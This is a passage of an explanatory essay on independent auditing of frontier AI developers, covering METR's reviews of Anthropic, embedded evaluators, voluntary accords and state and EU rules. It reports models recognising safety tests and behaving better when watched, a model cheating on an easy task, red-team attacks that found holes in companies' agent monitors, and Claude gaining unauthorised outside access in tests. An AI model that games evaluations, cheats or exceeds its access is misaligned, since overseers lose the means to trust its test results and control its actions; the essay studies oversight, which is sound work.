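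AAL-4 is meant to rule out material deception even by a well-funded company determined to cheat. Several teams with no shared dependencies would inspect sites at short notice, check tamper-evident records and take apart sample chips to look for hidden changes. Whistleblowers could earn rewards for reporting undisclosed computing. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to arms control and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety. Auditors would still have to trust that nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat or found an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

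According to Brundage and colleagues, neither of the two highest assurance levels is feasible yet. AAL-3 appears very difficult at best, and AAL-4 needs technology that is not ready.

### Cost, secrecy and false precision

The costs in the table are rough guesses, and they leave out some of the burden, such as the time a company's engineers spend answering questions. If audits are voluntary, responsible companies pay for them while careless rivals save the money. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem and want widespread participation. They also expect automation to reduce some costs, though the savings may go into more thorough audits as the risks grow.

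AAL-1 audits may not save money for a developer with several systems. Auditing six systems at $450,000 each would cost $2.7 million, which is close to the likely annual cost of a higher level, and would still not reveal whether the developer had other systems. AAL-1 makes more sense for a small developer with one product.

Confidentiality creates a different problem, because auditors who see more secrets can publish a smaller share of their evidence. A reader of an AAL-3 report might therefore have to take more on trust than a reader of a journalist's black-box test. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and publish a shorter version. Their proposed "auditor of auditors" would also check the work. This is reasonable if it sees the full evidence, but the public would still be relying on that body's judgment. Casper and colleagues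 want auditors to disclose their access and methods in any case, which they can usually do without revealing what they saw.

The levels may also suggest more precision than they provide. Each combines the audit's length and methods with the auditor's access and independence. An auditor might spend six months at a company, interview everyone and still not see the training records. It is unclear whether that would be AAL-1, AAL-2 or something in between, and the company would prefer the higher level. Customers might also mistakenly think AAL-2 means "safer than AAL-1". Financial auditors have a similar problem, because many people wrongly believe a clean audit guarantees there was no fraud.

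Brundage and colleagues present the levels as an initial vocabulary and want each report to state its assumptions. Without levels, a company could describe both a two-week test and a two-year investigation as "independently audited". The level number is useful as a heading for a list of what the auditor saw and what they took on trust, but would be misleading on its own. An auditor who met most, but not all, of the requirements for AAL-2 should award AAL-1 and explain which ones were missing.

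### Models that recognise tests

The AALs mainly address deception by companies, but an honest company's model may still behave differently when it detects a test. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that black-box audits of advanced language models show how those models will behave in practice. Cen and Alur argued in 2024 that black-box audit results were "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice, which may be true of a simple scoring model.

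According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. This figure doesn't show that the model was sure it was being evaluated, or that it changed its behaviour as a result. A model that suspected an evaluation just as often in real conversations might behave the same way there as in tests.

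However, models can often tell tests from real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, where they could sabotage safety research. The researchers tried to make the simulation hard to distinguish from real use. UK AISI later tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and neither spontaneously attempted sabotage. But when asked, every model in the tests could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use, so the institute could not rule out that the two models had behaved better because they knew they were being tested. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports similar abilities in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

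A deliberately pessimistic calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations, recognises 96% of tests, and always behaves well when it does. It will misbehave in only

0.10 × 0.04 = 0.004

or 0.4% of tests. The chance that it gets through 300 independent tests without misbehaving is 0.996³⁰⁰, or about 30%. Without test recognition, the chance would be practically zero.

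Evidence about the actual effect is mixed. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task that was easy to cheat on, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour". For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). The results come from a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

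*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study published by OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its performance substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect.

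The two results may be compatible. The line that peralice added mentioned a benchmark and hinted that it was about behaviour, so Fable 5.2 may have been reacting to the purpose of the test. Either way, auditors cannot subtract a fixed amount from every good result, because a test can make a model look better or worse than it is.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access because models may recognise a test without mentioning it in their reasoning text. Apollo tests models for deception, so it has an interest in getting more access. With white-box access, an evaluator can try to suppress the activations associated with being tested and run the test again. If the model then misbehaves more often, the original result was probably too favourable. If its behaviour doesn't change, the model may not have been adjusting to the test, or the evaluator may have suppressed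 the wrong activations.

Anthropic has used white-box methods to look for test recognition in its own audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5, the analysis linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The paper criticizes Anthropic for saying little about whether those choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot tell how far to discount the audit.

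UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews, reports that experts also disagree about whether staged tests designed to tempt a model into misbehaving provide meaningful evidence. Monitoring models in real use is an alternative, but it has its own difficulties. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that allow people to catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

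Comparing tests with real use is still the most direct way to measure the gap. Hsu and Arnesen write that they have started to track it, which they can do because OpenAI holds records of how people use its models. An outside auditor would also need those records, with customers' private details removed, but most auditors now have only the access of an ordinary user.

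## Outside assessment of frontier AI developers

METR is one of the few outside assessors that have had more access to a frontier AI developer than ordinary users have. It lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, published between October 2025 and November 2026. The last two came out 16 days apart but under different terms, so comparing them shows what an assessor gains from greater access and how much of that becomes public.

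### METR's review of October 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July. One part is about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in its February report.

Anthropic based this rating on eight claims. It argued, for example, that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the skill to do harm unnoticed), and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. It thought its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model misbehaved only in certain situations, but was less sure they would if a model was misaligned throughout. It acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. Anthropic also included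 Claude's review of the risk assessment, but this review was not independent because Claude is the system being assessed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe it as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After Anthropic commented on the review, METR clarified some wording and improved some of its methodology, but did not change its conclusions.

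The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

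METR's reason for agreeing matters because it may not apply to the next model. The invented numbers below show how a company and a sceptical reviewer could both call today's risk low while disagreeing about almost everything else. Each overall risk is the product of three probabilities.

| | Company | Sceptical reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Model has severe hidden misalignment | 5% | 30% |
| Safeguards fail to stop it | 50% | 80% |
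| Model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| **Overall risk today** | **0.0025%** | **0.024%** |
| **Overall risk if the capability figure rises to 50%** | **1.25%** | **12%** |

If its model were much more capable, Anthropic would have to defend its alignment training and safeguards, which METR found less convincing. A customer who remembered only that METR had agreed with the company would miss this.

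Since the reviewers relied on Anthropic's own document, they could find weak arguments in it but would have had trouble finding evidence that Anthropic had left out or never collected. Even with this modest access, they found a weakness in the monitoring that readers of the public report could not have seen. The veto is also a problem, because the public would never see a review that Anthropic had blocked. But Anthropic let METR publish a very critical review, which is some evidence that it was not using the veto to suppress criticism.

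### More access and more redactions

In November METR published a second review, which covered the part of the same report about automated research and development (R&D). The concern is that AI could speed up AI research so much that people can no longer manage the risks. This time METR had a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. Alongside the review it published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

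| | Misalignment review, 20 October | Automated R&D work, 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal report | A private version of the report and extensive other internal data |
| Anthropic's rights | Could veto the review or redact any of it | Could redact non-public information |
| Redactions | None | In the broader study, most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| METR's conclusion | Risk was low, mainly because capabilities were limited | Risk was low, but the models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

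METR saw far more in November, but readers saw a smaller share of the evidence behind its conclusions. Anthropic said it was redacting confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. This is plausible, since a competitor could use a description of how a company speeds up its research. But the redactions also mean readers have to rely more on METR's judgement, and METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

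METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, unlike readers of the audit of HireVue's hiring software.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger does. A company that both sets such a threshold and decides when its models have crossed it has a reason to decide late, so it is useful for outsiders to check.

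Outside reviews can also lead a company to revise its assessment. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR published both reviews and described the differences between them, so readers can compare its opinion before and after the changes.

### Testing the safeguards directly

METR has also tested companies' safeguards itself. According to its list of publications, a member of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026 METR described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which testers also found new vulnerabilities. These results are stronger evidence about monitoring than a review of a company's report, because the testers did not have to rely on the company's account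 of how well its monitoring worked. But three weeks of testing cannot show how many vulnerabilities remain.

In an earlier pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could redact information, but METR did not need their approval for the report. They could also withdraw without METR announcing it. This may have persuaded cautious companies to join, but it also meant that a company with alarming results could have left without the public finding out. All four stayed, but readers cannot tell whether any other company withdrew.

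### METR's ties to Anthropic

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is neither independent enough nor large enough to oversee Anthropic. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works in Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges suggests that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

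METR's criticism of Anthropic in October suggests that these ties have not made it a publicist for the company. But one critical review is not enough to rule out that the ties affected which questions METR asked or how strongly it worded its answers. METR could keep close friends and former partners of a company's staff off the team that assesses that company, though barring everyone with social ties would exclude too many qualified people.

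METR may depend on Anthropic more for access than for money. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it probably does not need to please any one company to pay its staff. But it cannot assess Anthropic's internal systems without Anthropic's permission. Gyges's strongest point is that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

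### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the arrangement whether or not other developers adopted it.

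An embedded evaluator can notice things that an occasional visitor would miss. Suppose a company's engineers switch off a monitoring system for two days in January because it is slowing down an urgent training run. An auditor who arrives in March may find the system working and a policy requiring it to stay on. An evaluator already working at the company could see the engineers switch it off, ask who approved this and read the messages in which they discussed the risk.

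The comparison with banking is imperfect because Anthropic can end an arrangement it entered voluntarily, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor for asking unwelcome questions. Evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff may also start to share its assumptions, or find it awkward to criticise people they like.

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, would lead work including red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

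Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the consultancy has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, although it thinks the money should come from pooled or government funding, neither of which exists for this purpose yet. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but the conflict of interest remains. Accenture might hesitate to publish a finding that would embarrass a company whose products it relies on for much of its own work.

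On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team of six METR staff access similar to an employee's. They received company hardware, office space and almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions. It can require METR to redact some sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

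Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence. Under these criteria, evaluators should not own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may meet this standard if Anthropic accounts for only a small part of its revenue, but it could still care a great deal about the partnership.

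Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a more precise task for these evaluators. A developer would make specific claims about safety, and the evaluators would try to verify or disprove them and then publish the results. For example, a developer might claim that its monitoring would catch an AI agent trying to copy the company's model weights. The evaluators could stage a hundred attempts and report how many the monitoring caught. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Apollo is an obvious candidate for the work, so it has an interest in the design, but specific claims would make it harder for either side to avoid scrutiny through vague language.

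### The evaluators' letter of 18 September

On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Joy Buolamwini, Miranda Bogen and Miles Brundage. They want all frontier AI developers to embed evaluators, on at least five conditions. The table compares these with Anthropic's arrangements:

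| Condition in the letter | Anthropic's arrangements in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluators control their own reports, have no other significant business with the company and receive no payment that depends on their findings | Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions; Accenture has significant other business with Anthropic |
| Several organisations cover different risks and can disclose their disagreements | METR, SecureBio and Accenture are involved |
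| Evaluators publish their methods, terms, access and findings, subject only to limited redactions | METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative |
| Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Anthropic pays Accenture directly; METR has raised $71 million in commitments |
| Evaluators have the same access as highly privileged employees | METR has almost the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment team |

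On the available facts, Accenture does not seem to meet the first condition. METR comes closer to meeting all five, but the November redactions show a gap in the third condition. The letter would let a company remove information to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic could argue that information useful to its competitors is intellectual property. A company could therefore follow the letter and still remove most of the important evidence, unless someone else decided which interests were critical.

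The fourth condition is the hardest for a company to meet on its own, because an evaluator may fear losing its contract or access even if the company promises not to retaliate.

Some signatories work for organisations, including METR and SecureBio, that could be hired as embedded evaluators, so they have an interest in more of this work. They accept that embedded evaluation is no substitute for greater public transparency and access for other researchers.

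In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, an article for the law and policy site Just Security, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. That depends partly on what happens if METR concludes that a model is too dangerous to use and Anthropic disagrees. METR can publish its conclusion, which might alarm customers, investors or a regulator, but it cannot stop Anthropic from using the model. Publication may be a strong deterrent, though a weaker one for a company that does not care about its reputation for safety.

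### The White House accord

On 29 September the White House released its Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Under the accord, the companies are to monitor risks, establish internal controls, and bring in independent outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. An internal team is to deal with any risks found, and an independent board committee is to oversee the findings and the response.

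The accord had no deadlines at first, but Stan reports that the companies agreed on dates with the government's AI task force in December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

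The order of these deadlines is odd because an auditor needs criteria, but a company can hire its auditor a month before it has to settle its internal standards. This could be useful if the auditor points out that the draft standards are too weak. However, an auditor who helps write the standards may later be reluctant to find them inadequate.

In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai recommends minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts, defined criteria and an independent check on the quality of their work.

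Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably benefit if companies had to hire accredited firms. Such a rule could also exclude specialist nonprofits that know more about advanced models. But the objection is sound. Under the accord, a company could announce that it had met the December deadline after hiring a team with METR's access and freedom to publish. Another company could announce the same after hiring a consultancy that already sells it other services, limiting the review to a single question and keeping the report private.

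Even a weak pledge may have some value. Once all six companies have auditors in place, journalists and legislators can ask what each auditor was allowed to examine, then compare the answers. A company that gives its auditor much less access than its competitors do would have to explain why.

### What the law requires

Laws in three US states define companies' duties more specifically than the accord does, but only one of these laws requires an audit. In the European Union, a code of practice helps developers comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Companies can decline to sign the code, but the Act still applies to them.

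| Rules | Main companies covered | Outside assessment | Reporting | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Not required, but a developer must describe how it uses outside assessors | Published safety framework; incident reports to the state within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million | No audit required | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
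| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier AI developers | Independent audit every year from 2028 | Similar to California and New York | Start of 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Tests by qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions | Reports to the EU's AI Office; some published summaries | Legal duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |

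California's law requires a developer to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing the risk of a new model, but it does not require the developer to use any. The law sets no test of assessors' independence and gives them no right of access. It also lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though the developer must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted originals for five years. Those originals would help a regulator who later suspected that the developer had removed something for a different reason.

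New York's law is stricter about the timing of incident reports. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for the largest companies. A company may worry more about bad publicity or a lawsuit than about the fine.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The value of these audits will depend on their criteria and evidence. If auditors mostly check whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, they will miss the risks that the framework omits. Annual audits may also be out of date by the time they are published. A report published three months after the end of the year it covers could describe a model that the company had replaced more than a year earlier.

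The EU code is the only one of the four that calls for outside tests of the models themselves. The evaluators must have relevant expertise and adequate security, and the developer must give them suitable access, information and time. But a developer does not need outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception is reasonable, but it means that a shortage of evaluators can leave the riskiest subjects with no outside test.

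The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, reports that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. Its members would benefit if regulators took this as a reason to wait, but independent experts also describe the field as small. The companies could help it grow by giving more organisations the access they need to gain experience.

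The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model. These powers do not depend on the code. Because the developer does not choose the experts, they are more independent than any assessor a company hires. Companies will take the powers seriously only if the Commission uses them often enough.

### Licensed private verifiers

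Some proposals would have the government license private firms to decide whether AI companies meet safety requirements. Supporters call these firms independent verification organisations. The idea resembles the "regulatory markets" that Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019.

In a typical version, a legislature or regulator decides which outcomes it wants, such as a very low risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Private firms apply for a licence by showing how they would test for these outcomes. Each developer chooses a licensed firm, which examines its models and certifies those that pass. The regulator watches the firms and can revoke the licences of those that are too lenient.

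Supporters argue that specialist firms could update their tests much faster than a legislature can amend a law and could pay higher salaries than a government agency. Competition might also lead them to develop cheaper and better tests. An embedded evaluator reports its findings, whereas a licensed verifier would decide, for example, whether a company may sell a model or receives legal protection.

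The design still lets the developer choose its assessor. In the laboratory experiment described earlier, auditors chosen by the firms they assessed were more likely to report favourably on a firm that was probably bad. Licensed verifiers might do the same unless the regulator assigned them or regularly repeated their tests.

A regulator would also struggle to judge verifiers by results if the harm is rare. Suppose that six developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that these chances are independent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is

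0.999⁶⁰ = 0.94

If lenient verifiers allowed the risk to double, the chance would be

0.998⁶⁰ = 0.89

The regulator would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the verifiers were doing their job from ten years without an incident. This problem is much smaller for common harms. A regulator could find out within months if certified hiring programs were producing many more complaints than expected.

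The reward for certification is also controversial. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have given developers certified by a licensed private body a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. This would encourage companies to take part, but if the verifier had missed a danger, the people harmed might find it harder to get compensation. A narrower reward, such as faster approval for government contracts, would give companies less incentive to take part, but would also do less harm when a verifier made a mistake.

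### CDT's conditions

CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys American proposals from legislators, the executive branch and industry. They range from audits of particular uses of AI to a government body that would approve models before release. CDT accepts that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in other kinds of expertise. But it warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want to know, that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse an AI system, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most.

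In a companion article, CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), Bogen and two colleagues set out eight factors they consider necessary for effective outside assessment. They worry that a badly designed scheme could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. They cite New York City's law on hiring software as an example of a scope too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

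METR's two autumn reviews covered catastrophic risks from misalignment and automated research, so they would not have revealed whether a chatbot encourages emotional dependence or gives women worse career advice. METR cannot cover everything, but a company would be claiming too much if it cited its embedded evaluators as proof that it acts responsibly in general. Rules that reward certification should therefore specify which harms the assessor examined and limit any legal protection to those harms.

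### Can assessors keep up?

Advanced AI may be changing too fast for anyone to audit it properly, and work by METR's researchers gives this view some support. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. In June 2026 METR tried and failed to estimate how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software tasks without help.

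Reviews also take time. METR published its opinion on the misalignment risk from Anthropic's July models 97 days after the date the report covered. By then it had published a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. METR had agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, so after three months its conclusion needed checking again.

The amount of evidence is another difficulty. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for signs that its models had gained unauthorised internet access, the first scan flagged 9.2 million of them. If six evaluators each read one flagged transcript a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, they would get through

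6 × 480 × 250 = 720,000

transcripts a year, and would need almost 13 years to finish. Anthropic used Claude to review them instead. Embedded evaluators would probably also have to use AI, preferably a model from another company.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science does not yet support talk of "auditing" and "verifying". In this view, companies seldom make claims about the loss of human control that outsiders could clearly confirm or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine that control. A model may also have learned to do well on alignment tests without being aligned. Even an honest, well-paid and independent auditor may therefore have no reliable way to tell whether a model might try to undermine human control.

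Cotra wants companies to make the evidence itself transparent, because researchers cannot develop good standards if they rely on the private judgement of a few evaluators. Anthropic defends private access on the grounds that some information could help malicious people or competitors. Both have a point, but secrecy is easier to justify for instructions for defeating a safeguard, which could help an attacker, than for the number of times the safeguard failed, which usually would not. Companies could publish much more evidence like these failure counts without waiting for a new institution.

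Giving outside evaluators wider access can also create risks. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, although it believed they had obtained no sensitive information. All four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems occurred in tests built by the same evaluation partner. These cases justify requiring good security from evaluators and checking their test environments before use, but they don't justify keeping evaluators out, because a company's own staff can make similar mistakes.

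Outside assessors can more easily keep up with the parts of a company that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a training run. They can also test monitoring systems directly, as METR did at Anthropic and OpenAI, even if they cannot measure everything a model can do.

Companies also control much of the timetable. If an assessor needs three months and a developer releases a new model every two months, the developer can give the assessor earlier access, pay for a larger team or delay the release. A regulator could require one of these measures for the most dangerous uses. Delay would cost money, and a company that delayed alone might lose customers to a less careful competitor, which is an argument for applying the requirement to all developers.
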